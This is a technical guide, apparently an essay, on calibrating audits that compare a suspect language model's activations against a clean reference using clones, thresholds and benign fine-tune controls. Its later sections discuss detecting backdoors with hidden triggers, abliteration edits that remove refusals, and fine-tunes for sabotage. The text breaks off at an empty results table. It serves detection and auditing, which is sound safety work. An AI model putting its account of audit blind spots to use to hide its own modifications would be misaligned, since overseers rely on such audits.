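*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on that records activations from models running on vLLM. The add-on can use ordinary hooks only in eager mode, where Python launches each operation. By default, it records activations as part of the CUDA graph and stores them in fixed areas of memory.

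Fixed memory creates another risk, which *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* describes in training. If every replay of a layer uses the same memory, a later run overwrites the activations from an earlier one. If an auditor runs a model with its adapter off, then on, and saves only a pointer to the layer's output each time, both pointers lead to the second run's activations, so the measured distance is exactly zero. *PreFT* (2026) warns of a related problem, in which a graph refers to memory the program has already released.

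The auditor can avoid overwritten results by copying the activations elsewhere as soon as each run finishes. Counting how often each hook runs reveals any that never ran. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used hooks to alter activations during training and rejected any run in which the count was zero, because the finished model would have looked like an ordinarily fine-tuned one. In their Zamba2 test, Kim and colleagues checked that each of the 38 layers had run exactly once per pass.

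### When the activations are not numbers

Some failures produce no distance, but a program may still report them as clean. In Khatri's study, Gemma-3-4B's activations grew too large for float16. Its third-layer activations remained finite at the end of the prompt, but every value Khatri recorded at layers 17, 26 and 34 was NaN, as were all the token scores. This happened on every dataset and at every batch size.

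A comparison such as "is the distance greater than the threshold?" is false when the distance is NaN, so a program that flags only distances above the threshold would pass the model. Kim and colleagues' five steps, followed literally, would also return "clean". Some programs replace NaNs with zeros or leave them out of averages, which makes the failure even harder to notice.

Once the model started generating text, the third-layer activations were still finite, but the model had chosen its tokens using NaN scores. Khatri therefore considered these activations meaningless and discarded them too.

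Unsloth's *Gemma 3*, a guide from a company that makes fine-tuning software, also reports infinite activations in float16. Its workaround keeps the activations between operations in bfloat16, so an auditor who uses it for one model should use it for both. In an error message quoted in *How to run GGUF with vLLM and ROCM*, vLLM rejects float16 for a Gemma 3 model because of "numerical instability". An audit program can also stop on numerical errors. The software in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study that alters a model's activations, checks every forward pass for infinite and NaN values and aborts any run that produces a NaN.

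### Finding the smallest change the audit can detect

An auditor comparing two models can adapt Kim and colleagues' approach by making a series of clones with known changes of increasing size:

1. Run the unchanged clone and record its distance from the reference at every layer. Check that all activations are finite, that every hook ran, and that two different prompts give different activations.
2. Run the code that will make the changes, but set the size of the change to zero. The distances should be the same as in step 1.
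3. Change one layer of the clone by a very small amount, then by about ten times as much, and so on. Use an early, a middle and a late layer, and several random patterns of change for each size.
4. Send each altered clone through the suspect's code path, with the same prompts, layers and number format as in the real audit.
5. Record the smallest change that the audit detects with every random pattern, separately for each layer.

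*Neural FOXP2* (2026), which describes a method for steering a model's choice of language, requires a version of step 2. The program must stop if an edit of size zero changes the model's scores by more than a set tolerance. In step 3, layers before the altered one should give the same distances as the unchanged clone. If they do not, the auditor may have misnumbered the layers.

The change can be to the weights or to the activations. For weights, a convenient choice is to replace each weight w in a layer with

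w × (1 + σz),

where z is a random number from a normal distribution and σ sets the size of the change. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) uses noise of this type because the researchers can increase it gradually, whereas setting activations to zero tends to make a model fail completely. Saving and reloading the altered weights also tests the loading code.

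However, a small σ may leave bfloat16 weights unchanged. The noise must usually change a weight by at least 0.2 to 0.4 per cent to move it to the next available value. If σ is 0.0001, that is at least about 20 standard deviations, so every weight will almost certainly round back to its original value, making the altered clone another clean clone. At σ = 0.001, at most about 5 per cent of the weights change. The auditor should therefore count the changed weights before running the model.

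Changing the activations allows finer control but does not test whether the program loads altered weights correctly. Suppose the auditor adds a vector whose length is a fraction r of the original activation's. If the numerical floor is f and the noise is perpendicular to the added vector, the relative L2 distance at that layer will be about √(f² + r²).

| Size of change, r | Distance if the floor is 0 | Distance if the floor is 0.01 |
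|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01005 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0141 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1005 |

In a float32 set-up with no noise floor, the smallest of these changes is obvious. With a floor of 0.01, typical of bfloat16 runs at different batch sizes, a change ten times as large raises the distance by only 0.5%. Matching the batch shapes and kernels is therefore worthwhile even if the auditor could tolerate some noise.

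Step 4 calls for the full audit because testing its parts separately may miss a problem in how they work together. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), which examines methods for detecting hidden signals in AI-generated text, likewise advises researchers to confirm that they can detect a known signal at the same text position and sample size as in the real test.

A positive control can itself be faulty. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) took directions that should have mattered for predicting particular concepts, removed them from models' activations, and checked whether its test detected the damage. The test did so in every case at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, but in only 7 per cent of cases at layer 8 of Pythia-410M. In 93 per cent of the Pythia-410M cases, removing the direction harmed predictions of the concept less than it harmed other predictions. We can therefore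 learn little about the test from its low detection rate there, because the intended damage mostly did not occur.

Detections close to the limit can also be fragile. *SteerCheck* (2026) reports positive controls for an audit of methods that steer a model's activations. Three results passed, which showed that passing was possible, but none held up under a more conservative analysis. Step 5 therefore requires detection with every random pattern instead of just one.

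Random changes test whether the pipeline can register a difference of a given size, but they do not resemble the effects of training. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether models can report on their own computation, adds a more realistic control by running its full test on a model fine-tuned to detect when its activations had been altered. An auditor could likewise fine-tune a copy of the reference to have a known behaviour and run the same comparison on it.

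## Turning clone measurements into a decision threshold

To claim that a suspect differs from the reference, an auditor needs a threshold distance that an unchanged model would rarely exceed. The auditor can set this threshold from clone runs if there are enough of them and they are done under the same conditions as the suspect's run.

### Giving the clone the suspect's conditions

In a matched-path design, the clone shares every step with the suspect: loading code, number format, batch shapes, hardware, prompts, extraction code and analysis.

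Suppose an auditor runs the reference and the clone in batches of 4, gets a distance of exactly zero, and then runs the suspect in batches of 16. In bfloat16, the change of batch size alone can move activations by about 1 per cent of their length, so even a suspect with the reference's own weights would seem to have changed. The floor is too low because the clone was run at the reference's batch size and the suspect was not. The floor can also be too high. If the clone runs in different batches on another GPU, its distance might be 0.01, and the auditor would then dismiss a real difference of 0.004 in a suspect that ran under the same conditions as the reference.

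The clone and the suspect model must also be measured the same number of times. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained on their own answers. As a control, they ran the same evaluation on the untrained model and counted the mathematics problems it seemed to have forgotten how to solve. Comparing two evaluations gave 5 such problems out of 1,163. But each trained model went through four evaluations, and a control with four gave a median of 8. For the same reason, an auditor should not compare the largest distance over 500 prompts for the suspect with the largest over 100 prompts for the clone.

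Each clone run should read the weights from disk again, because loading can introduce differences. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, found that the public checkpoint of Boltz-2, a model of protein structure, lacks 128 parameters that its own code expects. The missing parameters start out random, and the model then runs normally. A clone loaded separately would get different random values, and so show a distance from the reference, unless both loads used the same random seed. A clone that reused the reference's loaded weights would not reveal the problem.

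Sometimes an exact match is impossible, for instance because the suspect runs only on its owner's hardware. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) deals with a similar problem. It tests whether models do better on the published wording of benchmark questions than on rewrites, using never-published questions as the control. Since the control questions may not behave like the published ones, it adds an allowance for the mismatch and reports how the conclusion changes as the allowance grows. If the clone's highest distance is 0.013 and the suspect's is 0.020, an auditor could likewise report that the finding holds as long as the mismatch accounts for less than 0.007.

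### Repeating a configuration and changing it

Rerunning the clone with nothing changed usually gives bit-identical results. Changing the batch size, GPU or software shows how much the result depends on the configuration. An auditor should report these measurements separately, because finding no difference between repeated runs is no evidence about the effect of a different GPU. *DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models count objects in images, makes the same distinction. It estimates its noise floor from three repeats of every test and warns that this covers random variation in the models' answers but not variation between implementations.

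Pooling trusted runs from different configurations raises the threshold. *DiFR*, which checks a provider's work by replaying its text, sets its threshold from trusted runs of the correct model. The researchers pooled runs on two types of GPU, with the model either on one GPU or split across four. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the pooled runs varied so much that the main token-based score could no longer reliably detect two small faults: a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a bug that chose randomly between the top two candidates for 1 per cent of tokens. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect either fault.

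The researchers also had to decide what to accept as noise. Running Qwen3-30B-A3B in Hugging Face's library instead of vLLM produced deviations about as large as those from storing the attention cache in 8 bits, a change they wanted to detect, so they left the Hugging Face runs out of the main pool. Somebody else could reasonably have kept them in, so an auditor should list the configurations behind a threshold.

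Pooling can also distribute false alarms unevenly across configurations. Suppose four configurations contribute equally and one is much noisier. The highest 5 per cent of distances may all come from the noisy one, which gives it a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to avoid this in a test for whether a company selling access to a language model secretly answers some requests with a cheaper one. It takes the 95th percentile of the test statistic for each of 16 to 19 acceptable configurations, then uses the largest as the threshold. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent.

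Such a cautious threshold can make a weaker test useless. When the researchers calibrated two earlier methods on the same configurations, neither method could detect, with 200 requests, any of the simulated services that replaced 10 per cent of their answers. An auditor who controls both models should therefore match the configuration first and broaden the threshold only for conditions they cannot match.

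### A procedure for setting the threshold

1. Before running the suspect, write down the prompts, layers, token positions and distance measure, and a rule for turning all the distances from one run into a single number. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, such as 5 per cent.
2. Run the reference and save its activations.
3. Run the clone n times through the suspect's path. If the suspect's batches will vary, shuffle the prompts into new batches for each clone run in the same way.
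4. Save the distances from every layer and position, keeping those from each run together.
5. Sort the n run-level numbers from smallest to largest and use the k-th as the threshold, where k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
6. Estimate the false-alarm rate on clone runs that played no part in setting the threshold.
7. Confirm that the audit detects a deliberately altered clone in the same set-up.
8. Run the suspect once, and report its distance, the threshold and n.

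Rahimimovassagh and colleagues use the formula in step 5. At a 5 per cent rate, k is 96 for 100 runs. For 19 runs, k is 19, so the threshold is the largest clone distance. With fewer than 19 runs, k is larger than the number of runs, and no clone distance is high enough to serve as the threshold.

If every clone run gives a distance of exactly zero, the threshold is zero and the auditor doesn't need a quantile. The rest of the procedure applies to set-ups where the clone's distance varies.

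Step 6 matters because a threshold will nearly always look good on the runs that produced it. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, tested alarms meant to detect damage to a language model during further training. Wang set the thresholds using two healthy training runs, and at least one alarm still went off on another healthy run held out for testing. If clone runs are scarce, an auditor can leave out one at a time, set the threshold from the others, and count how often the omitted run exceeds it. The auditor can still use all the runs to set the final threshold.

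Testing the suspect repeatedly until it exceeds the threshold raises the chance of a false alarm. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per test and independent noise, an unchanged model has a 23 per cent chance of failing at least one of five tests. Regular monitoring therefore needs a method designed for repeated testing. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values to decide when an online model has changed. E-values measure accumulated evidence and can account for repeated checks of the data.

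### Why tokens are not separate clone runs

One clone run on 50 prompts of 100 tokens each produces 5,000 distances per layer, but they all come from the same loaded weights, software and choice of kernels. If batching the prompts differently would have triggered a noisier kernel, none of those distances would include the extra noise.

Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the example of a million data packets from one network simulation, which amount to one experimental unit observed a million times. The guide recommends summarizing each run as one number before calculating any statistics.

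A standard formula shows how quickly correlation reduces the amount of information. If any two of N measurements have correlation ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent measurements for estimating an average. With a correlation of 0.1, 5,000 tokens are worth only about 10, and adding more tokens can never raise this above 1/ρ = 10. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the formula to language models that judged the same items ten times. On one benchmark, the ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

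Repeating a deterministic run adds no information. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, ran each model 30 times on 225 scenarios and got almost the same answers every time. Treating the 6,750 results as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Varying the batch size can supply separate samples of the noise, since Khatri found that different batch sizes behave like separate draws. However, three batch sizes still give only three samples.

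Similar prompts need grouping as well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the responses to them, which reduces 195 rows in one measurement to 75 independent units. A wider range of prompts helps show whether a noise floor applies to other text, but it cannot replace more clone runs.

The auditor also cannot create more runs by comparing the clone runs with one another. Xu and colleagues had 11 evaluations of their untrained model, which form 110 ordered pairs. Each evaluation appears in 20 of those pairs, so one unusual evaluation affects many of the results.

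### How many runs are enough

If a threshold has a false-alarm rate p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent clone runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent clone runs without a false alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
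| 299 | just under 1% |

So an auditor who sees no false alarms in 30 runs cannot rule out a rate of nearly 1 in 10.

The upper limit on the false-alarm rate depends heavily on what counts as one test. Xu and colleagues tested their untrained model on 60 competition problems in each of the 11 evaluations and found no false improvements. They report an upper limit of 24 per cent if each evaluation counts as one test, or 0.5 per cent if each problem does. The lower figure assumes that problems in the same evaluation are independent, so the 24 per cent limit is safer for judging whether the next evaluation will contain a false alarm.

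Their study also shows that one clean comparison can mislead. They looked for problems that the untrained model never solved in 128 attempts but solved at least twice in another 128. In the first comparison, none of the 25 eligible problems met this condition. Across all 110 comparisons, 5.8 per cent did. Estimates based on four evaluations ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 per cent, depending on the four chosen. With nine evaluations, every estimate was within 2 percentage points of the estimate from all eleven.

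### Testing many layers

Ranking the suspect among the clone runs gives a p-value, which shows how unusual its distance would be for an unchanged model. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, give the usual formula:

p = (1 + number of clone distances at least as large as the suspect's) / (n + 1).

If the suspect is unchanged, its run is no more likely than any of the n clone runs to have the largest distance. This doesn't require a particular distribution of distances, but the suspect's run must be interchangeable with the clone runs, which is another reason to match the path.

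With n clone runs, the suspect's p-value cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a single test at the 5 per cent level needs at least 19 runs. The 5 per cent false-positive rate is an average over many possible sets of clone runs. For a particular set of 19, unchanged models could plausibly exceed the largest clone distance as often as 15 per cent of the time.

Testing 32 independent layers separately, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, gives an unchanged model an 81 per cent chance of failing at least one test. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5 per cent among the tests, but setting thresholds for such low false-alarm rates requires many more runs.

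| Tests | Level for each test | Minimum clone runs |
|---|---|---|
| One number for the whole run | 0.05 | 19 |
| 32 layers | 0.0016 | 639 |
| 32 layers at 4 token positions | 0.00039 | 2,559 |

The auditor can avoid most of this cost by testing only the largest distance in each run. Since some layers are noisier than others, it helps to scale them first:

T = the largest value of dₗ / mₗ over all layers l,

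where dₗ is the distance at layer l and mₗ is the clone's typical distance there, measured in separate runs. The auditor calculates T for each of 19 further clone runs and for the suspect. If the suspect's T is the largest, p is 1/20. Any layer whose scaled distance exceeds the largest clone T can then be reported as different, and the chance of wrongly flagging any layer of an unchanged model is still 5 per cent. Without the scaling, a noisy late layer would set the threshold for all the others.

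Requiring several neighbouring layers to exceed their own thresholds does not reliably prevent false alarms. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues tested such a rule on Boltz-1, a 48-layer protein model, using small classifiers trained on shuffled labels as negative controls. They set a 5 per cent threshold at each layer. Three consecutive layers exceeded their thresholds in 12 to 17 per cent of controls, whereas the rate would have been below 1 per cent if the layers were independent. Each layer makes only a small update to the previous one, so neighbouring layers tend to be high together. Requiring five layers reduced the rate to between 4 and 7 per cent. Shuffling the labels separately for each layer would have hidden the problem, so the researchers used the same shuffle throughout the model. Step 4 keeps each clone run's distances together for the same reason.

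Adding randomness can produce p-values below the usual minimum, but this is only a limited solution. Deng and Fu analyse a method that replaces each rank-based p-value with a random number between it and the next lower one. With 10 clone runs, a suspect beyond all of them would get a random p-value between 0 and 1/11. It would pass the 5 per cent test 55 per cent of the time, so the verdict would depend partly on chance. Deng and Fu conclude that randomization generally cannot replace a larger calibration sample.

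### An audit of 263 checkpoints

Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, show how the number of runs can limit an otherwise large audit. They examined 263 published image classifiers, most of which had undergone unlearning, a process meant to remove the influence of some training data. Besides trained weights, these classifiers store averages and variances of their activations. Shen and Li recalculated those statistics from data the models were supposed to keep, used hashes to confirm that the weights had not changed, and measured how the recalculation affected accuracy.

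For 221 of the models, they did this ten times with different random samples. They counted a model as displaced if its accuracy on the supposedly forgotten data rose by more than 1.2 percentage points every time. If the true median change were exactly 1.2 points, each result would be equally likely to fall above or below it, so the chance of ten above would be

(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098.

No change in accuracy, however large, could give a lower p-value. A Bonferroni correction for 221 models requires a p-value of about 0.00023 or lower, which would have taken 13 draws per model. Shen and Li instead used the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. When many p-values are tied at the minimum, this method counts them as findings only if there are enough of them, in this case at least 26.

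Whether the audit could certify a model depended on how many other models also passed. With ten draws and a margin of 1.2 points, 47 models passed, which was enough to certify all of them. When Shen and Li raised the margin to 2 points, 23 passed, too few to certify any, even though each had exceeded the stricter margin in all ten draws. With eight draws and the original margin, 48 passed, but the method would have needed 104 to certify any.

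In a later test on 118 models, Shen and Li used 13 draws, enough for a correction that limits the chance of even one false finding. They also compared ordinary accuracy scores from this test with those from the earlier one. The largest discrepancy was 0.033 percentage points, or one image, which they traced to kernels that depend on batch size. The discrepancy exceeded the tolerance they had set in advance, so they reported the check as failed.

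### Tolerances, quantiles and standardized scores

The run-level threshold can take several forms.

| Threshold | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute tolerance | A distance above 0.001 | May not suit the model, layer or number format |
| Quantile | A distance above the 96th of 100 clone distances | Needs many runs |
| Standardized score | A distance more than 3 standard deviations above the clone's mean | Depends on the shape of the distribution |

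An absolute tolerance is easy to apply, but one copied from another set-up can cause false alarms. A tolerance of 0.01, for example, is about twice the typical distance that Khatri measured between batch sizes for Gemma-3-4B in bfloat16, but below the typical distance for Llama-3.1-8B. An absolute tolerance is more useful for deciding how large a change is worth reporting. Shen and Li chose 1.2 points because that was the typical spread between models trained with different random seeds, then used repeated draws to establish whether a change exceeded it. An auditor can similarly require a distance to exceed both the clone's quantile and a minimum size chosen in advance.

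A quantile makes the fewest assumptions, so it is the best default when clone runs are cheap. A standardized score,

z = (suspect's distance − clone's mean distance) / clone's standard deviation,

can work with fewer runs, but then the standard deviation is itself uncertain. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) estimates the noise in benchmark scores by testing one already trained tool for interpreting activations with five different random seeds. To allow for the small sample, it uses a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which raises the usual multiplier for a 95 per cent test from 1.96 to 2.78. This adjustment still assumes roughly normal noise. Activation distances cannot be negative and sometimes have a long upper tail, which can make false alarms more common than the calculation suggests.

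The standard deviation should also come from the same model and layer as the suspect's distance. In *DecoyCount*, it ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 percentage points across models and conditions. The paper uses pooled noise to set a general threshold of 1.93 points for a difference between two runs. By the same formula, the threshold would be about 0.5 points for the quietest case and about 6.8 for the noisiest.

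Some auditors may prefer to report a distance as a multiple of the floor. That ratio is undefined when the floor is zero and unstable when it is tiny. At the floors Khatri measured for Gemma-3-4B, a distance of 0.05 would be about 10 times the floor in bfloat16 and 100,000 times in float32, although the activation change is the same. Adding a small constant to the denominator avoids dividing by zero but makes the result depend on the constant. The scaled maximum T has the same problem, so a layer with a typical clone distance of zero needs an absolute tolerance instead.

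Reporting the distance and the floor separately is clearer. Shen and Li planned to test one prediction with a ratio of median changes in accuracy, but the median change for one group of models was exactly zero. They reported that they could not evaluate that part of the test, rather than counting it as a pass.

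## What a clone cannot calibrate: the effect of ordinary fine-tuning

If a suspect's distance exceeds the clone's threshold, either its weights differ from the reference's or its run differed in some way. Neither is a sign of harm. Training usually moves activations much further than rounding does, whether the data taught the model to write better recipes or to sabotage code. A clone has had no extra training, so it cannot show how much of a suspect's distance ordinary fine-tuning would produce.

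### How far harmless training moves activations

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* gives an idea of the size of the effect. The researchers studied models fine-tuned to play Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. They used 20 secret words and four original models, which made 80 fine-tunes. For each one they calculated

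shift = ‖x − y‖² / σ²,

where x and y are the original's and the fine-tune's activations on the same text, both scaled to length 1. The denominator σ² measures how much the original model's scaled activations vary between neutral prompts. A shift of 1 therefore means that training moved an activation about as far as neutral prompts typically differ from one another.

| Original model | Median shift, neutral prompts | Median shift, Taboo prompts |
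|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 |

Training moved the activations even on neutral prompts, such as sentences about train departures or sourdough bread, which have nothing to do with the game. Multiplying the shift by σ² and taking the square root gives a relative distance that can be compared with a numerical floor. If σ² were 0.1, Qwen's neutral shift would be a relative distance of about 0.09, nine times what Khatri measured between batch sizes for Qwen3-8B in bfloat16. A larger σ² would widen the gap. Although these models learned only a party game, a threshold based on clones would probably flag most of them.

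The most harmful models also do not necessarily change the most. The same researchers tested a tool, built for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that turns activations into text and back. It was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary programming model that had trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens. On three models lightly trained to give reckless financial, medical or sporting advice, it worked about as well as on the original. An auditor who ranked these four models by how badly the tool failed would have investigated the programming model first.

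### A ladder of controls

The remedy is to add controls that have more and more in common with the suspect.

| Control | What the auditor does | What it rules out if the suspect's distance is clearly larger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean clone | Runs the reference's weights through the suspect's path | Rounding and pipeline errors as the whole explanation |
| Small random weight change | Adds random noise to the reference's weights | The effect of disturbing the weights by that amount in no particular direction |
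| Benign fine-tune | Trains the reference on harmless data | The effect of training in general |
| Matched fine-tune | Trains the reference by the suspect's recipe, leaving out the target behaviour | The effect of the recipe, topic and format |
| Several training seeds | Repeats the two fine-tunes with different random seeds | Luck in a single training run |

The random change is most informative when its size matches the suspect's weight change in each layer. Even then, a harmless fine-tune may well move activations further than random noise of the same size, because training tends to push weights in consistent directions.

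*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on one narrow topic leaves traces that an auditor can read even on unrelated text. An auditor examining a narrowly fine-tuned model therefore needs controls that were also fine-tuned on narrow, but benign, data.

A matched fine-tune copies everything about the suspect's training except the behaviour in question. If every clean model in a detector test was trained for half as many steps as every poisoned one, the detector could separate the two groups perfectly by measuring only the length of training. The same can happen with the learning rate, adapter size or example format. An auditor who has only the finished suspect will not know all of these details, but can train benign models under a range of plausible recipes and report the range of distances.

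Each training run counts as one observation, just as each clone run does. A test at the 5 per cent level would need 19 matched fine-tunes under the ranking method used for clones. Fine-tuning a large model that many times is expensive, and many auditors will therefore have to report the range from a handful of runs, without a p-value.

Suppose the clone's distance is 0.01, the random change gives 0.03, five benign fine-tunes give 0.08 to 0.14, and five matched fine-tunes give 0.11 to 0.16. A suspect at 0.15 is far above the clone and slightly above the highest benign fine-tune, but its distance is no reason for suspicion, because a matched model without the behaviour can move just as far. A suspect at 0.30 would be more interesting because its training had some effect that the controls lack, though the auditor would still have to find out what that effect was.

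### A crosscoder trained on two identical models

A distance measures the size of a change but not its content. Some newer tools learn to identify the content, and they need the same graded series of controls.

A crosscoder is a small network that learns one dictionary of features for two models. It takes both models' activations on a text, selects a few features, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of those features' vectors. Every feature has two vectors, d₁ for one model and d₂ for the other. Their relative length,

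R = ‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖),

shows whether the feature belongs to both models or mainly to one. Equal lengths give 0.5, and a feature found only in one model gives 0 or 1.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to overlook small changes, because using features common to both models reduces the rebuilding error most. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80 per cent of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models. They also added a second training objective, which is to minimize

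‖(y − x) − (W₂ − W₁)z‖²,

where x and y are the two models' activations, W₁ and W₂ hold the reserved features' vectors, and z records how active each feature is. The reserved features therefore have to account for the difference between the models.

Kassem and colleagues applied the tool to ten models with narrow trained behaviours, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. For each model, they tested the three reserved features that stood out most by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's vector in the activations while the model writes. In all ten models, at least one of these features influenced the trained behaviour.

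Such a sensitive tool might also find differences that do not exist. As a null test, Kassem and colleagues trained it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The reserved features had R values between 0.492 and 0.506, so the two vectors of each feature differed in length by at most about 3 per cent. None of these features passed the steering test or had a clear meaning in the texts that activated it most.

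The gap between this result and a real finding is fairly small. In one run on a fine-tuned model, the most extreme feature had an R of 0.525, a difference in length of about 11 per cent. (The paper prints the value as 52.5, presumably a percentage, since R cannot exceed 1.) With only one null run, it is hard to know how much the range would change with a different random seed.

The null test was also easy to pass. When the models are identical, y − x is zero on every matched input, apart from rounding, and the second objective is smallest when the two sets of vectors are the same. Training therefore pushes R towards 0.5. After a benign fine-tune, y − x is no longer zero, so the same objective pushes the reserved features to represent whatever the fine-tuning changed, and R would probably move away from 0.5 for some of them. Since the selection rule takes the top three features whatever their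 values, the auditor would have three candidates to investigate even in a harmless model.

Steering would not necessarily eliminate those candidates. If harmless training had taught a model to talk about gardening, adding a gardening feature might well make it talk about gardening more. The feature would reflect a real difference between the models but would be a false alarm for an auditor looking for harm. Running the tool on several benign fine-tunes would show how much such features normally stand out.

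Kassem and colleagues report a rate of 0 per cent for what they call method-level false positives. They count a false positive when a method fails to find any influential feature in a model that has a trained behaviour, which most people would call a miss. The figure therefore means that the tool missed none of the ten models. It does not measure how often the tool would raise an alarm about a harmless model.

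### Descriptions that fit every model

The tool in *Verbalizing Activation Differences* describes activation differences in writing. Even a clean clone is an awkward control here, because the tool scales every vector to the same length before describing it. If the clone matches the reference exactly, the difference is zero and the scaling fails. If the two differ by rounding noise, the scaling makes the noise as long as a real difference, and the tool may describe it just as fluently.

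As a control, the researchers searched each Taboo model's descriptions for the other models' secret words. This exposed the overuse of "book". "Song" was also overused, but less so, and most other words rarely appeared for the wrong model.

They repeated the control after training the tool further, with a reward for naming the secret word. On seven Taboo models left out of the training, the share of descriptions with the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Wrong words mostly stayed below 2 per cent, which suggests the tool was not just mentioning more everyday objects in general. Before the training, about 5 per cent of descriptions mentioned "leaf" whichever model they were about. This stopped after the training, but "snow" began to appear in up to 12.6 per cent of the descriptions of some models with a different secret word. A false-alarm rate measured on one version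 of a tool may therefore not hold for the next.

All the comparison models play Taboo, so they can show that the tool overuses a particular word, but not that it overuses talk of hints and secrets. The researchers counted such talk as a sign that the tool had detected the game, and they acknowledge having no control for it. When they used a smaller reward, at almost every token position nearly 100 per cent of the descriptions contained this vocabulary, and they concluded that the tool was describing the game regardless of its input. Comparison with models fine-tuned on something other than Taboo would have made the problem obvious.

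### Choosing the reference

All the controls so far depend on the auditor having chosen the right reference. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* shows what can happen when the auditor chooses the wrong one. Abliteration edits a model's weights so that the model no longer refuses requests, usually by removing one direction from its activations. The paper's audit uses two signals to look for this edit.

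One is the refusal gap. The auditor averages the reference's activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and takes the direction from one average to the other. In any model, the gap is the distance between the two averages along that direction. The signal is

ρ = suspect's gap / reference's gap,

which is near 1 if the refusal mechanism is intact and falls towards 0 as it disappears.

The other signal comes from the weights. Subtracting the suspect's weight matrix from the reference's gives a matrix of changes, whose singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure the strength of the change along separate directions. The signal is the share of the largest,

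E = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

averaged over matrices in the middle layers. Abliteration acts mainly along one direction, so E is close to 1. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 would give 9/11, or 0.82.

One suspect was an abliterated version of a Qwen3 chat model. Its E was 1.0 when compared with that chat model and 0.77 when compared with the base model from before chat training. Both references were clean, but the second comparison also included everything chat training had changed. The audit still detected the abliteration because it remained the strongest single component of the difference.

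This mistake would affect a plain activation distance more. Such a distance cannot separate one component from another, so even an untouched chat model would show the full effect of chat training, which an auditor might take for tampering.

The audit is also a good example of testing on benign edits, because it evaluated 37 harmless variants alongside 57 models from the same families that no longer refused. The combined score flagged 53 of the models that no longer refused and five of the harmless variants. Those five were three of the 26 benign fine-tunes and two of the nine merges, which combine the weights of several models. When the threshold came from other model families, the false-alarm rate was 11 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 22 per cent). Clones could not have supplied any of these figures, because a clone has a ρ of 1 and its zero weight difference leaves E undefined.

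The 37 benign models included none trained to refuse more, and the paper warns that its false-alarm rate is optimistic for that reason. In a separate test, a model trained this way also had an E of 1.0, so the weight signal cannot distinguish adding refusals from removing them.

### Training the reference to imitate the suspect

Matched fine-tunes are hard to make when the auditor doesn't know how the suspect was trained. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use the suspect itself as a guide. Their method has three steps:

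1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 everyday chatbot prompts and save its activations.
2. Fine-tune the reference until its activations on those prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's.
3. Run both models on a wider range of prompts and measure the distance that remains at the last prompt token.

Step 2 minimizes the squared relative L2 distance, summed over layers. The reference learns how training changed the suspect's processing of ordinary text, so those changes largely drop out of the comparison. The method targets behaviours that appear only under narrow conditions, such as a backdoor activated by a particular trigger. Everyday prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference has no chance to learn the response to it.

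Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspects with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A language model wrote 518 groups of ten test prompts, including a few groups that the researchers specified to be close to the triggers. They converted each group's remaining distance into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary groups. They also scored the ranking of the groups for each suspect from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour came first. The table gives results for seven suspects, using the cosine-similarity version of the distance. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set it off.

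| Hidden behaviour | z, trigger prompts | z, near misses | Ranking score | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
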